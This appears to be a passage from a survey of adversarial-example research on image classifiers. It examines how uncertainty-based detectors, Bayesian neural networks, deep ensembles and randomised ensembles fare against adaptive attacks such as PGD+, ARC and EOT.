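Here $p_s$ is the list of class probabilities from network $s$. With only two classes, $U$ is 0.018 if two networks give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80, and 0.48 if they give it 0.99 and 0.01. A limit of 0.02 on $U$ would accept the first input and reject the second. Smith and Gal's *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* shows that this variance is proportional to the leading term in an expansion of the epistemic uncertainty, which may explain why it works about as well.

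### Why researchers expected disagreement

An attack changes the model's label for an image without changing what a person sees. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that the attack must push the image off the surface on which natural images lie, because moving it along the surface would change what it shows. The sampled networks should disagree about images that lie off the surface.

Smith and Gal found some support for this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels overlays two faint digits, which is unlike anything in the training data. Blending the digits' compressed codes in an autoencoder gives an ambiguous but plausible digit. Total entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but epistemic uncertainty was high only for the pixel averages.

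Nobody had designed those blends to fool the model, though, and Smith and Gal also identified a problem with detecting deliberate attacks. Epistemic uncertainty can never exceed total uncertainty. If there are two classes and an attack raises the averaged probability of the wrong one to 0.99, total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so the networks' predictions can hardly differ. If the attack stops at 0.6, total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and the predictions can differ much more. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector can therefore evade it by continuing to raise the wrong class's probability after the label has changed. The theorem about ideal networks avoids this problem only by assuming that no such confident point exists away from the data.

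### The first detectors and the first break

Feinman and colleagues tested networks with Monte Carlo dropout, using 50 passes per picture. They ran one of their attacks, the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start), in two versions, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued well past that point. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures for which the network was more uncertain than it was for the original.

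| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2 | 74.7 |
| Iterative, stopped early | 99.2 | 83.4 |
| Iterative, continued | 60.7 | 4.0 |
| Saliency map (changes few pixels) | 98.7 | 93.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5 | 92.9 |

On CIFAR-10, continuing the attack left the model's uncertainty no higher than before the attack for 96% of the pictures. Feinman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that attacks generally increase uncertainty. Their full detector combined uncertainty with a density score, which measures how closely the model's internal representation of a picture resembles those of training pictures in the predicted class. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is no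 better than guessing.

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, found that uncertainty could distinguish altered images from ordinary ones, but cautioned that the problem needed much more research. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, reported that Gaussian processes rejected adversarial inputs in many scenarios, even with untuned uncertainty thresholds.

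In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then re-examined ten detectors, including both parts of Feinman and colleagues' method. The dropout detector caught 75% of the altered pictures on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack took no account of it. It still caught 60% when they used an adaptive attack that treated "adversarial" as an extra class to avoid.

This failure came from the attack's loss function, which uses a single constant to balance the size of the change against the need to fool the model. The dropout score depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no constant worked throughout the search. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors after choosing a suitable loss for each, though some attacks needed larger changes on simple datasets. Someone who stopped after the first adaptive attempt could have published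 the dropout detector as a partial success.

The density score failed too. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the nearest adversarial input scored as more typical of its predicted class than the original did of its own. On MNIST, the attacker could evade the score by increasing the average straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people began to notice the change.

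Carlini and Wagner also found a reason to distrust results on MNIST. One of the other detectors worked only because attacks usually brighten pixels near the border, which are black in almost every real digit. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the detector could not distinguish altered images from natural ones.

### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal moved to larger photographs and compared measures of uncertainty, because earlier researchers had mostly overlooked how the choice of measure affects detection. They took a pretrained ResNet, added dropout before a new final layer, and trained that layer to tell cats from dogs. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of unaltered and randomly noisy ones. The results below are for a budget of 5 brightness levels.

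| Attack | Labels changed (%) | AUC, total entropy | AUC, epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 56 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative | 90 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 92 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Total entropy did far worse than guessing at detecting the iterative attacks, because the model was more confident about attacked photographs than about unaltered ones. Only the epistemic part of the entropy seemed useful. Smith and Gal did not call dropout a convincing defence, since the attacks still succeeded with changes too small to see. They blamed this on dropout's crude approximation to the posterior and expected better approximations to be more robust.

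Feng and colleagues later found three faults in the code. One was the double softmax, which had also weakened attacks on accuracy. Another was that the normalisation layers were still in training mode, so they adapted to each batch. Because the code processed unaltered, noisy and attacked photographs in separate batches, this adaptation alone could have made the groups look different.

The other fault was that the code clipped the noisy photographs' pixel values, which ran from 0 to 255, to the range from 0 to 1. This destroyed most of the image and made all the noisy photographs look alike, and the networks barely disagreed about them. The detector could then score well without recognising attacks. Suppose half the comparison photographs were damaged and every damaged photograph had lower uncertainty than any attacked one. A detector that could only guess on the other half would have an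 AUC of $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75$, slightly above the best result in the table.

After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues found that rejecting the most uncertain photographs left accuracy on the rest unchanged or lowered it. Using epistemic uncertainty to choose which photographs to reject worked no better than using total entropy. The attack in this test used only ten steps and was not designed to lower uncertainty.

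### Attacking uncertainty on purpose

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, reversed the optimism of their group's paper from the previous year. They looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that would satisfy two conditions:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

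The attack looks for inputs that the model confidently assigns to the wrong class. A BNN's uncertainty changes too erratically for this search to work well, so the attack targeted a Gaussian process classifier, whose output is smoother, and the same inputs were then tested on a BNN. Each task had two classes, such as threes against eights or spam against ordinary email.

The attack always succeeded against the Gaussian process, although its confidence was sometimes just below 0.95. Hiding the uncertainty required almost no extra change to the inputs. For threes and eights, it raised the average change per pixel from 0.029 to 0.030. Many of the same inputs also fooled the BNN, which was often confident and had low uncertainty when it was wrong. On inputs designed against an ordinary network, the BNN's mistakes usually came with high uncertainty. Testing a detector only on those inputs would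 therefore make it look much better than it is.

Feng and colleagues attacked BNNs directly, with a method called PGD+ that has two stages:

1. Take 40 PGD steps that raise the loss of the averaged prediction, until the model gives a wrong label.
2. From there, take 40 steps that lower the total entropy of the averaged prediction, without leaving the budget around the original picture.

The second stage usually reinforces the mistake. If the first stage ends with a probability of 0.6 for the wrong class and 0.4 for the right one, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to push 0.6 towards 1. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct label, because the first stage uses the model's own original prediction. The two-stage attack worked better than using all 80 steps to attack accuracy alone, or accuracy and uncertainty together.

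### Measuring a detector by what it accepts

Selective accuracy is the model's accuracy on the inputs that it doesn't reject. Suppose a test set has 50 ordinary pictures, which the model classifies correctly, and 50 altered ones, which it gets wrong. With no rejections, accuracy is 50%. If the model rejects the 50 pictures it is most uncertain about, accuracy rises to 100% if those are the altered ones and falls to 0% if they are the ordinary ones.

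Average selective accuracy is the mean accuracy over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Feng and colleagues give its range as 12.5% for the worst detector to 87.5% for the best, with 50% for random rejection. Those limits would be correct if accuracy changed linearly with the rejection rate, but it follows a curve because the number of remaining pictures shrinks. For example, if half of 100 pictures are misclassified and a perfect detector rejects 25 of them, accuracy is 50 out of 75, or 67%, not 75%. The exact limits are $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\ln 2 = 15.3\%$ and $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2 = 84.7\%$, so some of the results below are closer to the worst case than they appear. A score can exceed the upper limit if the attack leaves some pictures correctly classified, as FGSM does.

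| Method | MNIST: FGSM | PGD | Two-stage | Fashion-MNIST: FGSM | PGD | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Variational, parameters | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| Variational, functions | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |

On MNIST, plain PGD alone, which does not target uncertainty, made every method except HMC perform much worse than random rejection. Smith and Gal had described this side effect. The second stage lowered the score of function-space variational inference much further, from 38.8% to 17.5%. On CIFAR-10, the three methods other than HMC all scored about 20% under the two-stage attack.

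### Why did HMC keep some signal?

HMC's score of 60.2% on MNIST is the best evidence that a good posterior helps with detection. HMC tended to be more uncertain about the altered digits than the ordinary ones. Resistance to the attack on labels doesn't explain the score, because HMC still scored 63.2% under plain PGD, which made it misclassify nearly every digit. Feng and colleagues regard HMC's lead over the less compute-intensive approximations as expected, but did not test what caused it.

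A better posterior is one possible cause, and the amount of training data is another. Feng and colleagues trained HMC on only 10,000 digits and mention no such reduction for the other methods. Fewer examples leave the posterior wider, so the networks disagree more. The attack may also have been weaker against HMC, because it drew ten networks at each step while the model's final predictions averaged 100. If HMC's networks differ more from one another, ten of them approximate that average less accurately. Repeating the attack with all 100 networks at each step would show how much of the signal remains.

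On Fashion-MNIST, HMC's score fell to 41.3%, which is worse than rejecting pictures at random. There are two possible explanations, but neither has been tested. First, the detector used total entropy, which is also high for ambiguous pictures, and clothing is more ambiguous than digits. HMC misclassified more of the ordinary clothing pictures than of the ordinary digits. The detector may therefore have rejected many ordinary shirts and coats before the altered pictures. Second, the attack budget was 0.1 instead of 0.3, so the altered pictures stayed closer to the training data, where the networks agree more.

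Even on MNIST, HMC's score is less than a third of the way from random rejection to perfect detection. The comparison also includes no ordinary network. A single network has a total entropy too, so the results don't show how much of HMC's remaining signal comes from averaging.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a more common use of BNNs than detecting attacks. A network that has learned only digits can't correctly classify a picture of a shoe, so it should decline to answer. The methods do this well when there is no attack. When Feng and colleagues mixed digits with clothing, all four methods scored about 84%, close to the maximum of 84.7%.

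They then altered only the unfamiliar pictures, using PGD to lower the model's uncertainty about them. The figures are average selective accuracies on an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

| Method | Digits, with clothing as unfamiliar: no attack | PGD | CIFAR-10, with house numbers as unfamiliar: no attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 | 47.2 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
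| Variational, parameters | 83.9 | 18.0 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| Variational, functions | 84.1 | 15.5 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

The CIFAR-10 scores were close to the lowest possible, meaning the models rejected nearly all the genuine CIFAR-10 photographs before the altered images of house numbers. Function-space variational inference had the best scores without an attack and the worst with one. FGSM, a one-step attack, hardly affected the CIFAR-10 results, so a test using only one-step attacks would have missed the problem.

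This attack is easier than changing a label to a chosen class, because the attacker can succeed with any confident answer. It also shows that how well a detector works on naturally unfamiliar pictures does not reliably predict how well it works against an attacker. According to Feng and colleagues, others had already broken this kind of detection for ordinary networks and deep ensembles.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

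An attacker can also damage a system without changing the labels it predicts. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that, according to Feng and colleagues, makes a model less certain about images it classifies correctly and more certain about those it gets wrong. The attack applies to both ordinary networks and Monte Carlo dropout.

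Suppose a model classifies eight of ten medical scans correctly and refers the two most uncertain ones to a doctor. If those two are the mistakes, every scan the model handles alone gets the right answer. After the attack, the two most uncertain scans are ones the model classified correctly, so the doctor checks those and the two mistakes go unchecked. The model's overall accuracy is still 80%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. The attacker needs to know the correct labels, which limits where the attack can be used.

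The 2025 attack by Arce and colleagues, which steers the whole predictive distribution towards a chosen target $\pi_A(y)$, doesn't have this requirement. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_A(y) \,\|\, p(y \mid x', D)\right)$$

If the target puts all its probability on one wrong class, the attack is an ordinary targeted attack that also makes the model confident. If the target gives every class the same probability, the attack makes the model as uncertain as possible, so a system that rejects uncertain inputs gives no answer. Arce and colleagues report that their methods were notably effective against predictive uncertainty.

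New ways of representing uncertainty need the same kind of test. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) proposed a network that assigns belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes. The thesis illustrates the network's behaviour under FGSM attacks on MNIST, at budgets of up to 0.05. This isn't enough to show that the network's uncertainty reveals tampering, since Feng and colleagues found that several detectors that scored over 80% under FGSM failed under PGD.

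### Is detection any easier than classification?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022), Tramèr argued that knowing when to decline to answer is not much easier than finding the right label, by showing how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier.

Suppose a model with a detector withstands a budget of $\varepsilon$ on some picture $x$. It accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and for every altered version within $\varepsilon$ it either gives the right label or declines. The following procedure then classifies any version $x'$ that an attacker has altered by at most $\varepsilon/2$:

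1. Search all the pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts.
2. Return the label that the model gives to that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original picture $x$, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$. If the search finds a different accepted picture first, that picture is at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$, so its label must be right. A detector that withstands changes of 8 brightness levels on 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures would therefore give a classifier that withstands changes of 4 levels on the same 80%.

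Nobody could run this classifier. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a search within 4 levels of each would cover nine settings per value, or about $10^{2931}$ pictures. A practical detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier were equally robust. But the argument applies to any detector, even one that relies on a perfect posterior. Feng and colleagues conclude that a claim of reliable detection deserves as much scrutiny as a claim of robust classification.

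## Do ensembles and random choices among networks stop an attacker?

Averaging over posterior samples neither stopped PGD nor reliably revealed it. A deep ensemble might do better, because its members come from separate training runs and can differ more than samples around one solution. The attacker then has to find a single change to the image that fools the networks jointly, and how hard that is depends on how much the networks have in common.

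### Why one change can fool many networks

Suppose a network's score for a class is a weighted sum of 784 inputs, and none of these inputs has anything to do with the correct label. Training has no reason to give such nuisance inputs any particular weights, so say that the weights come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ moves every input in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by

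$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{784} |w_i| \approx 0.1 \times 784 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 3.1$$

The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, is the average size of a number drawn from a standard bell curve.

If a defender averages the scores of $n$ networks, the attacker's shift depends on the networks' average weights. When any two networks' weights for the same input have correlation $\rho$, the average weight has standard deviation $0.05\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$, and the attacker's shift shrinks in proportion to it.

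| Networks | Correlation | Standard deviation of the average weight | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.050 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.016 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.036 | 2.2 |

If the correct class leads by 2, the attacker fools the single network and both correlated ensembles, but not the two independent ensembles. With a correlation of 0.5, all the networks share half the variance of each weight, and averaging removes only the other half, so even a million correlated networks would still allow a shift of 2.2.

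The same numbers explain why attacks transfer between networks. An attack aimed at one network shifts another network's score by about $\rho \times 3.1$, which is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and about zero if the networks are independent.

Real networks are far from independent because they learn from the same pictures and pick up many of the same patterns, including faint ones that people can't see. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises a common hypothesis that networks share more adversarial inputs when their loss gradients point the same way at a picture. The members of some ensembles have far more in common. BatchEnsemble, for example, saves memory by giving its members one shared set of weights with small individual adjustments. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained a four-member version on MNIST and found that the members almost never disagreed, even on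 unfamiliar pictures, so averaging them changes almost nothing.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a more optimistic calculation for a majority vote among models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. It proves that if an attack fools each model independently, the chance that it fools the majority falls exponentially with the number of models. For example, an attack that fools each model 30% of the time would fool a majority of eleven only 7.8% of the time. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the attack was designed against some other model, but not when a white-box attacker sees all eleven models and looks for changes that make them fail together.

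### Training networks to differ

Ordinary training leaves a lot in common, so several groups added a penalty for similarity. One early method, GAL, trains the members so that their loss gradients point in different directions. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) works on the predictions instead. Its training loss for a picture is

$$\sum_{m} L(\theta_m, x, y) \; - \; \alpha\, H(\bar{p}) \; - \; \beta\, \text{Vol}^2$$

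where $H(\bar{p})$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. To compute the volume, ADP removes the correct class from each member's list of probabilities and rescales the rest to length 1. For two members, $\text{Vol}^2$ is 0 if they spread the leftover probability over the wrong classes in the same way, and 1 if they put it on entirely different classes.

Suppose the correct answer is "cat". If both networks put all their remaining probability on "dog", the attack succeeds once the averaged probability of "cat" falls below 0.5. If one network puts it on "dog" and the other on "truck", the averaged prediction stays "cat" until its probability falls below a third. This makes the attack somewhat harder, but the penalty doesn't stop a single change to the input from lowering the probability of "cat" in both networks.

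ADP's developers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked ADP in their 2020 study of thirteen defences, noticed that its reported accuracy at a budget of 0.02 was 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a network trained on adversarial inputs. They also noticed that the original attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the original picture, such an attack can reach the limit only if it never changes direction.

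They tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per picture to 7%. They then added an attack that, like the boundary attack, starts from a heavily altered picture and moves towards the original. After a few repetitions accuracy was 0%, and none of these steps required a new idea about ensembles.

Two other ensembles in the same study tried to make members differ by design:

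| Defence | How the members differ | Accuracy claimed on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | They spread leftover probability over different wrong classes | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns a different yes-or-no grouping of the ten classes | 57% at 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | Each stores its numbers at a different precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

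The error-correcting ensemble's developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and cited the drop to that level as evidence against gradient masking. But no classifier can beat chance at that budget, and chance is 10% with ten equally common classes. The reported accuracy was too high because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the computed gradients unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed this chain, much as Feng and colleagues later bypassed the double softmax in BNN code.

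Two later methods try more directly to reduce transfer. DVERGE generates adversarial inputs from one member's weaknesses and trains the other members to label them correctly, so that each relies on different fragile patterns. TRS comes with a mathematical bound on transfer, which shows that the networks must be smooth as well as have different gradients. If their gradients change direction quickly, two networks whose gradients differ at the original picture may still have similar gradients a short distance away, which an iterative attack can exploit.

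DVERGE does reduce the transfer of attacks between networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested three networks that DVERGE's developers had released. Each was about 87% accurate on inputs built against either of the others, but inputs built against the network itself fooled it every time. Low transfer therefore shows only that the networks have different weaknesses, and how much protection this gives depends on how the defender combines them.

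### Drawing one network at random

A defender can keep several networks and draw one at random for each query, which takes less computation than averaging all their outputs. The attacker has to choose how to change the input before the draw.

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues used game theory to argue for randomisation. They showed that, for any classifier without randomness, a randomised one can be more robust against attackers who don't themselves randomise. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always makes the same choice loses to anyone who knows it.

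A small example shows how much drawing a network at random helps. Two networks classify an input of two numbers. Network A's score is $0.9 - \delta_1$ and network B's is $0.9 - \delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the attacker's changes to the two numbers. A positive score means the right label. The attacker may make any change with a straight-line length of at most 1. The loss in the table is cross-entropy with natural logarithms.

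| Change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ | A's score | B's score | Average score | Average loss | Correct answers with a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 50% |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 100% |

A defender who always uses A gets this input wrong under attack. Choosing a network at random gets it right half the time, since no change within the budget fools both networks. Averaging the scores gets it right every time, because the attacker can lower the average only to 0.19. On this input, random choice is better than either network alone but worse than averaging, though averaging takes twice the computation.

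### Attacks on a random choice

The usual attack on a randomised defence, which averages the gradient over many random draws at every step, is called expectation over transformation (EOT). With $k$ draws, the estimate is

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta_j, x, y)$$

If the true average slope for a pixel is 0.1 and individual draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, a single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws raises this to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. PGD uses only the sign, so enough computation removes the protection that comes from noise.

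When a defence chooses at random among only two or three networks, an attacker can compute the average loss over them exactly. Pinot and colleagues tested their own defence against PGD on this average loss. They trained one network on adversarial inputs and a second on inputs built against the first, then chose between them at random. The pair was far more robust than a single adversarially trained network.

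Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that maximising the average loss is the wrong goal for an attack. In the example above, the change with the highest average loss is (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither network, while (1, 0) has a lower average loss but fools one of them. PGD starts from equal scores and follows the diagonal, so it fools neither network and the defence wrongly appears perfect. They proved that this kind of PGD can miss adversarial inputs for randomised ensembles of linear classifiers. Training members to have different gradients makes the problem worse, because the gradients can cancel in the average and leave the attack with no direction to follow.

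Their own attack, ARC, counts how many draws a change would fool:

1. Take the networks in order, starting with the one the defender uses most often.
2. Approximate the network as linear near the current point, and find the shortest route to a wrong label.
3. Add enough of that route to the current change to fool this network, then rescale the result to fit the budget.
4. Keep the new change if it doesn't raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

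For deep networks, ARC repeats this in small steps because the linear approximation holds only nearby. In the two-network example, it fools A first. Fooling B as well would make A correct again, so ARC stops at a 50% success rate. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if every network labels the original correctly and an adversarial change exists within the budget, ARC finds one.

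They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence on four datasets. The attack budget is 8 brightness levels (4 on ImageNet). The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, PGD on the average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-20 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
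| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

On every dataset, the pair went from clearly better than the single network to slightly worse. Stronger versions of PGD would not have exposed this weakness. With ten random restarts, PGD's average loss increased, but the pair's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 61.1% to 63.0%.

The size of the fall on CIFAR-10 makes sense because the defender used the first network about 90% of the time. If the attacker can always fool the second, expected accuracy is at most $0.9 \times 45.7 = 41.1\%$, close to the 40.7% measured with ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the best policy was to use the first network every time, which is no longer a randomised defence.

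They also drew at random among the three DVERGE networks. Accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC. This shows that networks with different weaknesses are a liability when any one of them may have to make the prediction alone. Averaging their predictions instead might do better, as it did in the example.

Some randomised ensembles may still work despite this failure. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) develops a theory of when randomising helps and how to set the probabilities, then uses it to design a training method called BARRE. The paper reports that BARRE is about as robust as both a single adversarially trained network and MRBoost, an averaging method that beats single networks but needs four times the computation. These results suggest that the main benefit of choosing a network at random is to save computation.

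### An attacker who can try again

Expected accuracy measures performance when each picture is submitted once. Many attackers can submit the same altered file repeatedly and need only one success, for example to get a banned picture past a filter. If a change fools a randomly drawn network with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is $1 - (1-q)^n$.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 22 tries |
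|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | >99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 90% |

In the defence of Pinot and colleagues, the weaker network answers about one query in ten. An attacker who can fool only that network would have about a 90% chance of getting through within 22 tries. Against an attacker who can keep trying, a randomised ensemble protects a picture only if *every* member withstands the attack, so adding a weak member can only make it less safe. Monte Carlo dropout with one pass per query has the same problem. An average over a fixed set of networks avoids this because it returns the same answer each time.

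A defender could make the random choice of network depend on the image, so that identical files always go to the same network. But an attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel by one brightness level.

### Combining different defences

A defender can also combine different defences that are meant to cover each other's gaps, rather than networks that do the same job. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three such combinations, knowing fully how each one worked. They used about 100 pictures per dataset and measured the straight-line length of the change needed to fool each combination.

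The first, an ensemble of specialists, uses 21 networks for MNIST's ten classes: one generalist trained on all of them and 20 specialists, two for each digit. One of the two is trained on the classes that FGSM tends to confuse with that digit, and the other on the remaining classes. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a class all predict that class, the system accepts the label with full confidence. Its developers expected that no attacker could get unanimous agreement on a wrong label.

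He and colleagues added up the losses of the generalist and the relevant specialists and searched for a change that lowered the total. For every picture, they found one that made all of these networks vote for a wrong class picked at random. The average size of the change was 2.50, against 1.38 for a single network. The ensemble made attacks harder, since the changes had to be about 80% larger, but people could still easily read the digits.

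The second combination joined three detectors on CIFAR-10, including the density score of Feinman and colleagues, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. An attacker had to change a picture by 0.11 on average to fool the undefended classifier, and by 0.18 to fool the classifier and all three detectors, which is still invisible.

He and colleagues suspected that transfer between detectors had made this easy, so they measured it. Inputs built to evade either of the other two detectors also evaded the density score more than 90% of the time, while inputs built against the density score evaded the others only about 20% of the time. A defender who had run only the second test might have concluded that the detectors complemented each other well, but an attack on all three still needed very little distortion.

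The third defence, feature squeezing, gives one network several versions of the same picture, such as one with fewer colours and one smoothed by a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It rejects the picture if the predictions differ too much. The detector was right more than 99% of the time on one test set when attackers ignored it. Warren He and colleagues included the smoothing in their search and evaded the full detector on every picture. Smoothing by itself gave no protection. On MNIST with a three-by-three filter, the attack changed pictures by 1.29 on average, slightly less than without the filter.

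### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, revived the idea of combining several views in a more elaborate form. Although the name suggests many networks, the main defence averages over the layers and noisy inputs of one network, and not over parameter settings. It has three parts:

1. Make copies of the picture at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, add random noise, small shifts and colour changes to each, and feed the whole stack to the network at once.
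2. Attach a simple classifier to several of the network's inner layers. The researchers had found that when an attack made the final layer see a car, the inner layers often still saw a dog.
3. Combine the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer.

CrossMax subtracts each predictor's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across predictors. It then takes the median for each class or, when the predictors are layers of one network, a score near the top. Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" the scores (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 10). A plain average favours "dog", 3.3 to 1.3, because of the third predictor's score of 10. After the first subtraction the scores are (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0), and the second changes nothing. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins.

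Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at the usual budget, without training on adversarial inputs. That would have put the defence among the best known. When they altered a picture without limit so that the model would assign it to a chosen class, people could recognise that class in the result. This often happens with robust networks, so it gave them further reason for confidence.

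*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found severe gradient masking. Random noise made the loss jump between neighbouring points, and the CrossMax rule hid directions an attack could use. In the example, the median for "cat" is exactly 0 and stays there under any small change, so its gradient is zero. The re-evaluators also tested the original attack by retraining the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial input nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the pictures.

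They trained the defence with the published code and strengthened the attack in stages. Their models were somewhat less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the original paper's larger models. The figures are robust accuracies on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, built on a copy that takes a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
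| Same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The biggest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from building adversarial inputs against a version of the defence with CrossMax replaced, then testing them on the real defence. Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Both results are still better than the near-zero accuracy of an ordinary network, but far below the claimed accuracy.

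The first version of this re-evaluation contained an error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the allowed change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original picture, so the total change could be ten times the limit. An error like this can make a defence look worse than it is, whereas the errors in BNN code had made defences look better. Fort discovered the mistake, and the table comes from the corrected version. The researchers now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program.

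Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used CrossMax to combine ten separately trained ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 6 brightness levels, robust accuracy with CrossMax was 17 times that with a standard average. They measured this with two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, the kind CrossMax hinders, and the corrected re-evaluation did not cover this ensemble. The obvious next test would be an attack built on the plain average of the ten networks.

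### Posterior samples as a tool for attackers

Sampling many plausible networks can also help attackers. Black-box attackers who rely on transfer build their adversarial inputs on substitute networks, called surrogates. They are, in effect, uncertain about the target's parameters, and a posterior describes that uncertainty.

Averaging makes an ensemble harder to attack, but it also makes the ensemble a better source of attacks on other networks. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.5, an attack built on one surrogate shifts the target's score by 1.6. An attack built on the average of ten surrogates shifts it by 2.1, because averaging cancels the surrogates' individual differences and leaves what they share with the target.

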